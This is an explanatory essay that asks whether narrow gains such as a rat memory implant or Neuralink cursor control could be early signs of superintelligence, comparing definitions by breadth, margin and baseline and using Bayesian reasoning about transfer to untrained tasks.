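# Do narrow performance gains show any sign of superintelligence? What would count as evidence

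## The question, and why rats and cursors come into it

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. It might be a machine, an enhanced person or a mixture of the two. Discussions of how people would notice it coming mention two demonstrations of brain implants. In one, an electronic implant improves a rat's memory. In the other, an implant lets a paralysed person move a cursor across a screen by thinking about the movement. The question is what would have to be true for either demonstration to be a first sign of superintelligence.

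Several people have made the suggestion, some more strongly than others. Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, profiles Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Vance asks whether a man moving a cursor with his mind is a sign that humans and machines will become one, and reports that Musk thinks so. The commentator Stephen Downes discussed an experiment in which researchers transplanted human brainlike tissue into rats a few days old, and the cells grew into the rats' brains. He took it as a hint of augmented human intelligence, decades away. Vance is writing about merger and Downes about enhancement, both of which are some way short of superintelligence.

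A forum exchange between Roundlay and RedMan, in *All of Roundlay's Comments + Replies*, comes closer. Roundlay asked for a link to a study about "augmented rats". RedMan could not find it, but offered an "extremely loose" definition of superintelligence as a natural intelligence, physically connected to a machine, that performs at an otherwise unattainable level in some dimension of intelligence. RedMan's example was digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat back after hearing them once. A large improvement in digit span would meet this definition, and RedMan believes existing technology could produce one.

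On that definition, a rat whose implant raises its memory above the normal level for rats would arguably already qualify. The answer therefore depends heavily on what "superintelligence" means.

### Bostrom's definition and the five routes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a much higher bar in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he tentatively defines a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A candidate must be much better than people at almost everything. Bostrom leaves open how the mind works and whether it has conscious experience, so an animal or a person with an implant would qualify if their performance met this standard.

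Bostrom does not count the chess program Deep Fritz as a superintelligence, because it is smart only within chess. When he applies the term to superhuman performance in a single field, he names the field. An "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best human engineers but need not be good at law or poetry. If a person were wired to Deep Fritz, RedMan would have to count the pair as superintelligent, while Bostrom would see a person who had become extremely good at chess.

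With a bar that high, it may seem odd that anyone brings up rats. The reason lies in the routes by which Bostrom thinks superintelligence could arrive. His book discusses five:

- Artificial intelligence, meaning software that can learn, cope with uncertainty and form useful concepts for itself.
- Whole brain emulation, which copies a particular brain into a computer. Bostrom describes the procedure in an article for a general audience, The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*: preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, pass the slices under microscopes, let software trace the connections, and run the resulting model on a very large computer.
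- Enhancement of biological brains. Nutrition and drugs belong here, but Bostrom expects more from genetics. On his figures, choosing the best of two embryos would add at most about 4 IQ points and choosing the best of a thousand about 24, on the assumption that parents had complete information about the common genetic variants involved.
- Brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it.
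- Networks and organizations, where the superintelligence would belong to a well-connected group and no single member need be especially clever.

Bostrom argues that having several routes to superintelligence makes it more likely that at least one of them gets there. If he is right, there is some reason to watch for progress on all five, including progress in animals. A participant in *SRG 4*, an online reading group that worked through the book chapter by chapter, objected that there are not really many routes and that they are not independent. This reader thought that enhanced brains, interfaces and organizations all run into limits, which leaves only the digital routes. If so, a result with an implant has much less bearing on superintelligence.

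Brain emulation is one route to superintelligence on which success in a small animal would be a step towards the human case. Bostrom describes a sequence that starts with a roundworm of 302 neurons and continues through honeybee, mouse and rhesus monkey to a human being. After the first step, the gaps are mostly a matter of size, so engineers could learn a good deal from a working mouse emulation about how far they had left to go. Bostrom places the rat implant under a different route, brain–computer interfaces, which he considers unlikely to produce superintelligence. The rat experiment is his reason for granting that this route is "not entirely without promise", but he immediately lists questions the experiment left unsettled, beginning with whether the method works for larger numbers of memories. He mentions the cursor a page earlier, as a help to patients who cannot move or speak.

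"First sign" can mean that the rat or the cursor user already has a little of what a superintelligence would have a lot of, or that the demonstration makes a later superintelligence more likely, whoever or whatever that turns out to be. A person can reject the first claim and accept the second. Bostrom makes an argument of the second sort in his article for The Conversation. He says enhanced humans would never keep up with machines, but because they were smarter they would make faster progress in computer science and so bring those machines sooner. An implant that made researchers more capable could matter in this way without making any of them superintelligent. But it would have to make them better at research, and a better score at remembering levers doesn't come close to showing that.

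### The terms, with everyday examples

On a list of twenty tasks from an accountant's working week, a pocket calculator beats the accountant at arithmetic and can't do the other nineteen. Its *breadth*, the share of a stated range of tasks on which it beats the people it competes with, is one in twenty. The range has to be stated because breadth depends on it. If the list were twenty sums, the same calculator would win on all of them.

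*Margin* is how far above the competition a system performs on a given task. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide from the same reading group, notes that one baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A baker who bakes twice as many cakes of the same quality has a large margin on output and none on quality. Bostrom divides superintelligences in a roughly parallel way: some would do what humans do but much faster, some would consist of many smaller intellects working together, and some would manage intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do. A claim about margin therefore needs to include the measure used.

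Both breadth and margin depend on the *baseline*, meaning the people or animals used for comparison and the training, tools and time they have. A runner who covers ten kilometres in 45 minutes may win a race against office colleagues but finish well behind club runners. A student who gets a higher mark with the textbook open has not outperformed classmates who had to work without it.

A *narrow gain* is an improvement on one task or on a few closely similar tasks. For example, a commuter who discovers a shortcut to the office gets to work sooner, but other trips take as long as before. A *general gain* is an improvement across many dissimilar tasks, including ones that nobody trained for. A short-sighted person who puts on glasses for the first time can read road signs, follow a tennis ball and recognise friends across the street, without having practised any of these.

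The glasses give the wearer a large, general improvement, but only up to ordinary eyesight. A gain can therefore be general without raising someone above the human baseline, and a superintelligence would need to be both general and above that baseline.

The last term is *evidence*. An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more likely under the first than under the second. A wet pavement in the morning is evidence that it rained overnight, because pavements are usually dry after a dry night. But if a lorry hoses down the street every night, the pavement is wet whether or not it rained, so looking at it gives no information about the weather.

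Suppose a rat with an implant scores higher on a memory test. The score would rise if the implant had made the rat more intelligent in general, but also if it had only strengthened the one signal the test depends on. The result may be excellent evidence that the implant does something, but it does little to show which of these happened. To find out, someone would have to test the rat on a task the implant was not built for.

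### Different doubts about the rat and the cursor

MIT Technology Review (2011) described the rat device as a tiny chip with 32 electrodes that restored a lost memory function in rats and also improved their short-term recall. The improvement deserves some respect, since the animals did better than rats normally can. But the test is very simple. According to *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, a paper on a later, related experiment, the rat presses one lever, waits for up to 30 seconds, and must then press the other lever when both appear, which a person could do by remembering the word "left".

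So the baseline is other rats, or the same rats without help. That baseline suits the experiments, but it can't show whether anything exceeds human performance. Bostrom also asks whether the subjects would still benefit if, unlike rats, they could write things down. A human memory implant would have to compete with pen and paper, and a gain that disappears when the comparison group can take notes is modest. The review *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) still describes memory implants as largely exploratory.

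The cursor case involves people rather than rats, so the doubt is about what they have gained. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) explains that the implant records activity in the brain areas that control the hands and arms and turns it into digital commands, bypassing the damaged nerves. The person could already decide where the cursor should go, but the injury had taken away the means of moving it there. The practical benefit is considerable. El Español's *Elon Musk logra un gran hito* (2026) reports that trial participants now steer powered wheelchairs through such a cursor, and that 26 people worldwide had the implant by the end of June 2026, though the device is still experimental.

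How impressive this looks depends almost entirely on the baseline. The gain is enormous compared with what the same person could do the day before surgery, but small or absent compared with what somebody with a working hand can do with a mouse. Génération-NT's *Déjà 21 patients équipés, Neuralink passe à la vitesse supérieure !* puts the average mouse user at 8 to 10 bits per second, a measure of how quickly a person conveys information to the computer, and reports that several participants have passed that level. Tesla Mag, working from the company's publications, reports more cautiously that several have reached that range, and names one who exceeded it. More recently, Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reported a speed above that of healthy people. Cursor users are therefore mostly, but not only, regaining an ability. Where they go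 further, they do so at pointing, according to figures from the company that makes the implant.

Neither demonstration comes near meeting Bostrom's two conditions. The rat has no measured margin over humans, and the cursor user has at most a small one on a single task. The results could still be evidence of something broader if performance on one task predicts performance on others. Participants in *SRG 4* disagreed about whether intelligence is a single dimension, and one of them compared it to computing, where a higher clock speed makes everything that depends on the processor run faster, while an arithmetic coprocessor makes the machine far better at arithmetic. This participant suggested that a single measure might work for comparing people, because human brains have much the same layout, but not for machines whose parts engineers can add one at a time. An implant built for one memory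 task looks more like the coprocessor. The lever test alone cannot show which kind of improvement the implant made, because either would raise the score.

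## How many tasks, and how much better: definitions of superintelligence compared

An implant that works like a coprocessor improves one operation and leaves the rest unchanged. That would count as superintelligence on the loosest definition but fall far short on the others. Every definition has to specify which tasks count, whose performance a system has to beat, and by how much, but definitions often leave one of these out. Aguilera Briones (2026) makes this criticism of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks, in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort the test allows. How these are specified largely determines whether a system qualifies as AGI, and the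 same is true of superintelligence.

### From one dimension to every domain

RedMan's forum definition sets the lowest bar because it requires a person joined to a machine to achieve otherwise unattainable performance in only one dimension. A single test could prove this, for example if a person repeated back forty digits with an implant and seven without it. In an exchange with Roundlay, RedMan suggests that modest hardware, such as a link from a few peripheral nerves to an ordinary computer memory, would probably be useful.

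"Otherwise unattainable" could mean unattainable for this person or for anyone. On the first reading, a patient with a memory impairment whose implant restored an ordinary digit span would be superintelligent. The second reading avoids that result, but a gain on one dimension would still be enough to qualify as superintelligence.

The *Levels of AGI* framework, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first presented in 2023, sorts systems by performance and generality, and gives the one-task case a separate name. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the performance thresholds for general systems. Level 2 requires performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, Level 3 the 90th and Level 4 the 99th. A Level 5 system outperforms all humans.

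The version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists three narrow systems at Level 5: AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes; AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi; and the chess engine Stockfish. A Level 5 system that is also general, meaning that it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, is called "artificial superintelligence". The table marks that entry as not yet achieved. It also has a "broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that cope with diverse tasks in several domains. The extra column is sensible because many real systems would fit neither extreme.

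To show that a system belongs at Level 5 in the general column, someone would have to compare it with people on a wide range of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Morris levels, finds that existing efforts miss the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Level 5 also sets a baseline and, roughly, a breadth, but not how far a system must exceed the baseline. Percentiles can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone, so a system that slightly beats the best person on every task reaches Level 5 along with one that beats the best person a hundredfold.

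In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, so a slight advantage would not be enough. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better machines, which would design still better ones. Taken literally, "all" means that a machine would not qualify if a clever person could keep up with it in even one activity. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions.

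A participant in *SRG 4* replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's definition and asked whether the argument still worked. One reply imagined an ultraintelligent wasp that was far superior to ordinary wasps in everything they do with their brains but still could not build a simple computing machine. Similarly, a rat could outperform all other rats at every mental task, which is more than any implant has achieved, and a human might still notice nothing remarkable.

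In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nobody has a scale for measuring the distance from mouse to human, so the comparison illustrates the margin more than it provides a test for it. On this scale, a rat that remembers better than other rats is still at the mouse end. Chalmers did not want his argument to depend on intelligence being a single quantity, so he also offered a version that needs only a capacity that can improve itself and that correlates with other capacities people care about.

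*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the most demanding numerical threshold. It uses "ASI" for a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, which rules out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means matching or exceeding 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

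Genewein and colleagues limit the human baseline to the tools of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, the baseline would keep moving, and in the extreme case humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it. Fixing the tools at 2010, when nobody could have built a superintelligence, rules this out.

No one is going to hire 20,000 experts to work for a decade without newer computers, so the nearest thing to a fair comparison would be a problem that a large field has already tried and failed to solve for ten years or more. If a system solved it in a few months, that would be strong evidence about that problem. Evidence of superintelligence would require similar results in many other fields.

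Genewein and colleagues also consider a second definition, under which a system counts as an ASI if it does as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They think this bar is higher, potentially by quite a bit, because people using AI might themselves reach far into the superintelligent range, and they stay with the first definition. The second is easier to test, at least one task at a time, because researchers can add people and see whether the results improve. A modern chess engine probably passes at chess, so this test also has to cover many tasks before passing it means much.

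They also concede that a system that performed at expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. It would not outperform specialists in their own fields, but no single person is a specialist in every field, so it would outperform any individual human in almost all of them.

### The Legg–Hutter score

All of these definitions rely on a list of tasks that somebody has to draw up. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without one. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they propose a formal measure that covers every task a computer could pose:

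$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program. All that matters is which action it takes after each history of observations and rewards.
- $\mu$ is one environment: a small world that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent would be one.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
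- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, the weighted sum over all environments.

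To get the score, one would place the agent in each environment in the set, work out its expected reward, and multiply that reward by the environment's weight.

Nobody can finish that calculation. The set is infinite, though that alone might still allow an estimate. The deeper problem is that $K$ depends on finding the shortest program for each environment, and confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those keep running without producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs without ever establishing that it has found the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a procedure can approach the value without reaching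 it, and proposes an approximation for practical use. Program length also depends on the programming language, so two testers who choose different languages could rank the same agents differently.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The weights can also make a narrow gain look like a broad one. Suppose an agent's reward rises from 0.5 to 1 in a single environment with a complexity of 10 bits. Its score rises by 0.5 × 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.0005. The same improvement in 2²⁰ environments of 30 bits each, a little over a million, would raise the score by the same amount, so you can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

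Genewein and colleagues use the score only for orientation. They like that it makes intelligence a continuum, with AGI some way along and ASI a good deal further, but they set no numerical threshold for either. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, is at the far end because it gets the highest possible score by definition. It is also incomputable, so any real machine can only approximate it.

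### A coverage formula and the flaw in its margin

For a definition that someone could apply to test results, a better place to look is Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they can use, and Chojecki ranks AI systems in a similar spirit, from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5. The tests come in families of similar tasks, with at least five tasks per family, and each task receives a quality score from 0 to 1. For each family $F_i$, Chojecki defines a margin:

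$$m(F_i)=\frac{q_A(F_i)-q_H(F_i)}{s_i/\sqrt{n_i}}$$

Here $q_A$ is the system's average quality on the family and $q_H$ is that of a team of human experts, or of the best existing automated system, under the same conditions. The number of tasks is $n_i$, and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, a measure of how much the system's lead varies from one task to the next. (Chojecki's notation for the bottom line is different, but the quantity is the same.) A family counts as covered if its margin reaches a threshold, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is then the share of the $N$ families that pass:

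$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: m(F_i)\ge 2\}$$

Coverage has an advantage over the Legg–Hutter score because it counts families, so a very high result in one cannot make up for failures in the others. It is very close to breadth as the previous section defined it. Level 5 requires coverage of at least 0.95 and also requires every family to pass. The second condition already implies a coverage of 1, which Chojecki acknowledges, explaining that the 0.95 stays in as a reminder. In effect, Level 5 includes both Bostrom's "virtually all" and Good's "all", and a system must meet the stricter "all" to qualify.

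The margin is less successful. It divides the system's lead by a standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so it measures how confident a tester can be that the system is ahead at all, not how far ahead it is. Suppose a system leads the experts by 1 point on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 10. On 25 tasks, the standard error is 10 divided by 5, or 2, and the margin is 0.5, which fails. On 400 tasks, the standard error is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5, and the margin is 2, which passes, even though the lead is still 1 point.

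The opposite error is also possible. A system that leads by 30 points on five tasks, with a standard deviation of 40, has a standard error of about 18 and a margin of about 1.7. It falls short of the threshold of 2, although its lead is thirty times larger. That threshold is also too lenient for so few tasks. The usual 95 per cent standard requires a margin of roughly 2 in large samples, but about 2.8 with five tasks.

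Chojecki sets further conditions for level 5, including innovation, economic performance and two large steps up on an overall index after level 4, but these do not reliably specify how much better a system must be. The index combines scores on ten axes, such as planning and memory. Each axis runs from a baseline to a reference point, and anything above the reference point is cut off. When the reference point is an expert team's performance, a system that equals the team and one that beats it tenfold both receive the maximum score.

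A tester could fix this by naming the smallest lead that should count as "greatly exceeds", say 20 points, and passing a family only if the lead minus two standard errors is still above 20. More tasks would then make the verdict more reliable, but a 1-point lead would fail however many tasks were used.

Chojecki also offers a proof that a level 3 system, a "baby AGI", will reach level 5 in finite time if certain conditions hold. One condition is that the margin in every family keeps growing at some minimum rate until it passes the threshold. The proof therefore assumes that superiority spreads to every family, so it can't be used as evidence that this happens.

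### One enormous gain or ten modest ones

Even with good margins on every task, somebody has to combine them, and the method can decide whether a system counts as superintelligent. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the best human scores 1 on each. One system scores 1,000 on the first task and 1 on the other nine. A second scores 3 on all ten. A third scores 59,049 on the first task and 1 on the other nine.

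| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times better on one task, equal on nine | 100.9 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 3 times better on all ten | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 59,049 times better on one task, equal on nine | 5,905.8 | 3 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten, which gives the first system a score more than thirty times the second's. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which puts the second system ahead. Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean for the overall index because it penalises systems with uneven scores, and a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero.

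The geometric mean is an improvement, but the third system shows that it can still be misleading. Being 59,049 times better at one task and no better at the other nine gives the same geometric mean as being three times better at all ten, because 59,049 is 3 to the power of 10. An advantage that large is plausible if the task is arithmetic and the measure is speed. A person with a computer program for long sums could have it and be ordinary at the other nine tasks.

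Only the minimum score rules out both lopsided systems, and it is the closest match to Good's "all". To match Bostrom's "virtually all", one could ignore the lowest one or two scores and use the next lowest, which gives the same result here. With the minimum, though, one badly designed task can disqualify an otherwise outstanding system. All of this also assumes that "3 times better" is meaningful on every task. It is for speed or number of errors, but nobody knows what it would mean for a poem.

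Measuring breadth and margin separately is safer than looking for the perfect average. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects definitions of AGI and superintelligence, includes one proposal that does something similar. It measures generality as the distribution of tasks an agent can solve, and capability as how far up the scale of task difficulty the agent gets on average. Neither measure involves a comparison with humans, so both would still need a human baseline.

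### Hard cases

A calculator on its own wins at arithmetic and nothing else. When someone uses it, the question is whose ability has improved. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, report a common distinction between enhancements, which change a person's own functioning, and useful tools. On that view, a calculator does the multiplication for people without changing their mathematical ability. Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" as a wider term that covers both. RedMan's definition depends on physical connection, while Bostrom's does not. A calculator wired to a nerve would therefore meet RedMan's definition, but the same calculator in a pocket would not, although both give the same answers.

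Most definitions classify **a chess engine** the same way as the calculator. Erler and Müller compare Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, with the less narrow AlphaZero, which is superhuman at three games.

A firm such as an aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, which no single person can do. On that task, it far exceeds Good's baseline of any one human being. But it has no obvious advantage at writing a sonnet, so it would still fail his requirement to exceed that baseline on all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues exclude firms more directly, because their baseline is the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, and a real firm can at most equal that.

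Participants in *SRG 4* disagreed about whether organizations run into limits. One saw no upper limit for a team of humans with better and better AI, and someone replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The second DeepMind definition suggests a way to settle such a dispute in a given case, which is to remove the people and see how much the team's performance drops.

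A participant in *SRG 4* pointed out that even someone three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann on an IQ test would lack the time and storage to be an expert in every field at once. Given a while to study, though, this person could perhaps master any one field better than any other human.

So the verdict depends on whether the test measures what the genius can do today or what the genius could do after preparation. Good's wording, "can far surpass", is compatible with both. A tester could make it precise by allowing a fixed period of study before each task, say six months. The genius might then pass each test taken separately but never be able to pass them all in the same year. Software can avoid this human limit because, as Genewein and colleagues note, a digital system can be copied together with everything it has learned. They allow a single ASI to consist of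 millions of instances, each of which could study a different field.

### Whether many narrow systems add up

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI might take the form of many separate services, each built for a bounded task, with no single all-purpose agent. If 100 systems each greatly outperform experts at a different one of 100 tasks and can do nothing else, each system has a breadth of 1 in 100, while the collection has a breadth of 100 in 100. The collection seems to meet Bostrom's definition if it counts as one intellect.

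A collection of specialist systems might not work so neatly in practice. Someone or something has to recognise which system a problem calls for, and if a human does this, the collection can go no faster than the human. Many important tasks also combine several kinds of work. Running a drug trial takes statistics, medicine, law and negotiation, and a decision in one affects the others, so systems that are each excellent may still run a mediocre trial. The hardest difficulty is a new kind of problem, which a fixed collection has no system to handle. Drexler answers that the services would include some for developing new services. That is a good answer, but a collection that can produce a specialist for whatever comes along has acquired a general ability to learn, and this ability accounts for much of what the collection can do.

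On the face of it, one more narrow system adds one task out of 100. It adds more if the method behind it will also work on some of the other 99. Deep Blue's engineers built in chess knowledge, very little of which was useful for other tasks. AlphaZero starts from the rules and learns by playing against itself. DeepMind used this method for Go, chess and shogi, training a separate network for each game. The method is therefore broader than the players it produced, each of which is as narrow as Stockfish.

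Genewein and colleagues make a related distinction about AIXI: because it is a learning algorithm, they think it is fairer to compare it with another learning algorithm than with a finished model that has stopped learning. Tests of breadth need a similar distinction. A tester has to say whether the candidate is the trained player or the training method, and then credit it only with its own results. Even if the candidate is AlphaZero's training method, its record here is three board games with exact rules and a clear result, which is little evidence of how it would do on tasks that have neither. The distinction also applies to implants, since a device may serve a single function while the technique for building it works for several.

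### The objection that generality is the wrong goal

Some researchers think breadth is the wrong requirement. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that even humans are not general. People call Magnus Carlsen good at chess because they compare him with other people, but a program that is easy to write plays far better. They say humans do well at the kinds of task evolution prepared them for and fail to notice the other kinds.

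Their second argument is that a system with finite resources has almost nothing left for each task if it spreads them over an unlimited number of tasks. The "No Free Lunch" theorem also shows that no single learning method is best for every problem, and training on several tasks at once can make performance worse when the tasks conflict. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do each task worse than a specialist would, unless it contains specialised parts.

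"Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" is a proposed replacement for AGI. It means a system that can *learn* to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks humans can't do. The measure is how quickly the system learns new skills, so proof would be a record of learning times, and a high score on a fixed list of tests would count for little.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the argument confuses general with universal intelligence. They say a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and that within their actual limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

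Goldfeder and colleagues seem right that no machine with finite resources could achieve superintelligence if it meant excellent performance on every computable task. But Bostrom's definition covers domains of interest, and the definition from Genewein and colleagues covers tasks of human interest and activity, which is a far smaller set. The theorem has limited force against these definitions because it concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally, while the problems people care about share a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. How much structure they share is an empirical question.

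The new definition also requires breadth. "Any task humans can do" is about as wide a range as Good's, but the system may learn each task first, which would suit the genius with too little time. The range beyond human abilities is less clear because it includes only tasks that have "utility", a word Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not defined. Fast learning on one task would still be a narrow gain, so a claim to have met their standard would need a stated list of tasks, as with the other definitions, along with the learning time for each.

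## When a gain on one task is evidence of a gain on many

Nobody can test a system on every task people care about, so any claim about breadth rests on a sample of tasks. For the rat and the cursor, the sample is a single task. One test can sometimes support a general conclusion. For example, an employer who gives applicants a short reasoning test learns something about how they will handle work the test doesn't cover. But if one applicant's score doubles after a weekend of practice questions, the employer shouldn't expect the applicant to have improved at everything else.

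### The missing premise

People who infer a general gain from a narrow one usually reason like this:

1. Performance on task A rose.
2. Performance on task A depends on a general ability.
3. Therefore the general ability rose.

Both premises can be true even if the conclusion is false. A cyclist's time up a hill depends on both fitness and wind, so a faster time with a tailwind doesn't show that the cyclist is fitter. The second premise gives one possible cause of a higher score, but there may be others. To reach the conclusion, we would also have to know that nothing else affecting task A changed enough to explain the gain.

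A simple model makes the gap easier to see:

$$\Delta x_A=\lambda_A\,\Delta g+\Delta s_A$$

- $\Delta x_A$ is the change in the score on task A.
- $\Delta g$ is the change in general ability.
- $\lambda_A$ is how strongly the score depends on general ability.
- $\Delta s_A$ is the change in everything that matters for task A alone, such as familiarity with the format, a useful trick, or a device that serves only this purpose.

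An experiment on task A measures only the left-hand side of the equation. Suppose $\lambda_A$ is 1 and the score rises by 10 points. General ability may have risen by 10, stayed the same while the task-specific part rose by 10, or fallen by 5 while the task-specific part rose by 15. A second task helps because its equation contains the same $\Delta g$. If the two tasks share nothing except general ability, a rise on both is hard to explain unless general ability rose.

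### How far one result should move the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose someone gives a subject an enhancement designed to improve performance on task A. The figures in this example are illustrative. Before seeing any results, a reader gives the enhancement a 1 per cent chance of improving general ability, or odds of 1 to 99. The rival hypothesis is that any effect is limited to task A. If the enhancement improves general ability, the score on A has a 90 per cent chance of rising. If any effect is limited to A, the chance is still 60 per cent, because the enhancement was designed for that task.

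If the score on A rises, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds of a general improvement go from 1:99 to 1.5:99. The probability rises from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, so a general improvement is slightly more likely than before but still very unlikely.

Selective reporting weakens even this evidence. If laboratories publish only their successes, every published result will show a rise on task A, whichever hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so another published success gives no reason to change the odds.

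Tasks that nobody trained for are far more informative. Suppose a general improvement has a 0.9 probability of raising the score on each such task, while a task-specific improvement has only a 0.1 probability, through luck or measurement error. Each higher score then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of a general improvement. Every row of the table starts from odds of 1 to 99 that the improvement is general.

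| What the experimenter sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a general gain |
|---|---|---|
| A rise on the trained task only | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| A rise on one untrained task | 9 | 8.3% |
| Rises on two untrained tasks | 81 | 45% |
| Rises on three untrained tasks | 729 | 88% |
| Rises on the trained task and three untrained ones | 1,093.5 | 92% |

The ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent given the hypothesis. That is, someone who already knew which hypothesis was true would learn nothing more about the other tasks from hearing that one had improved. Three tests of remembering lists would not meet this condition, because a trick for lists would improve all of them. If the three tests always rose or fell together, the second and third would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 8.3 per cent.

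Independence can also fail when the tasks look completely different. Suppose that, under the task-specific hypothesis, there is a 5 per cent chance that the enhancement makes the subject more eager to do well, and that this eagerness would raise all three scores. Suppose also that each score still has a total probability of 0.1 of rising. The probability that all three rise then increases from 0.001 to about 0.05. The likelihood ratio falls from 729 to about 14.5, and the probability of a general gain falls from 88 per cent to 13 per cent. An experimenter can reduce this problem by giving a comparison group something equally motivating to do.

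### Differences between people and changes within one person

The employer's reasoning test works because scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together across people. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and proposed a common factor, *g*, to account for it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the research since then. In a typical set of tests, one statistical component accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between people. The general factors from different, independently assembled sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95.

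Suppose tests A and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with the common factor and share nothing else. Their correlation with each other is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If an applicant scores two standard deviations above average on A, the best guess for their score on B is 1.28 standard deviations above average. Now suppose an average applicant learns a trick that raises their score on A by two standard deviations. This applicant has the same score on A as the first, but the best guess for their score on B is still the average.

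The correlation exists because genes, health and schooling affect many abilities over many years, so someone who does well on one test has usually had advantages that help on others. A trick, a drug or an implant that raises one score is a new cause, so the correlation is only weak evidence that it will raise the others.

Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from *psychological g*, a real capacity that causes it. Some researchers think psychological g is the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. If they are right, an enhancement that raised it should improve performance on almost everything. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores could correlate without any such capacity. He proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. An enhancement that improved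 a few of these processes would then help only with the tests that use them. Correlations between people's scores are compatible with both accounts, so they can't show whether an enhancement would help broadly or only on some tests.

Digit span is a good example of the difference. Psychologists have related memory span to intelligence scores, and many intelligence tests include digit span for that reason. But it is not obvious how far the link extends, even when comparing different people. *Memory span as a measure of individual differences in memory capacity* points out that two earlier studies of span had compared types of material rather than people, which left open whether people with longer spans also do better on other memory tests. Two psychologists had an unusual opportunity to answer a separate question, which is what happens when one person's digit span improves enormously.

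### The student who learned to repeat eighty digits

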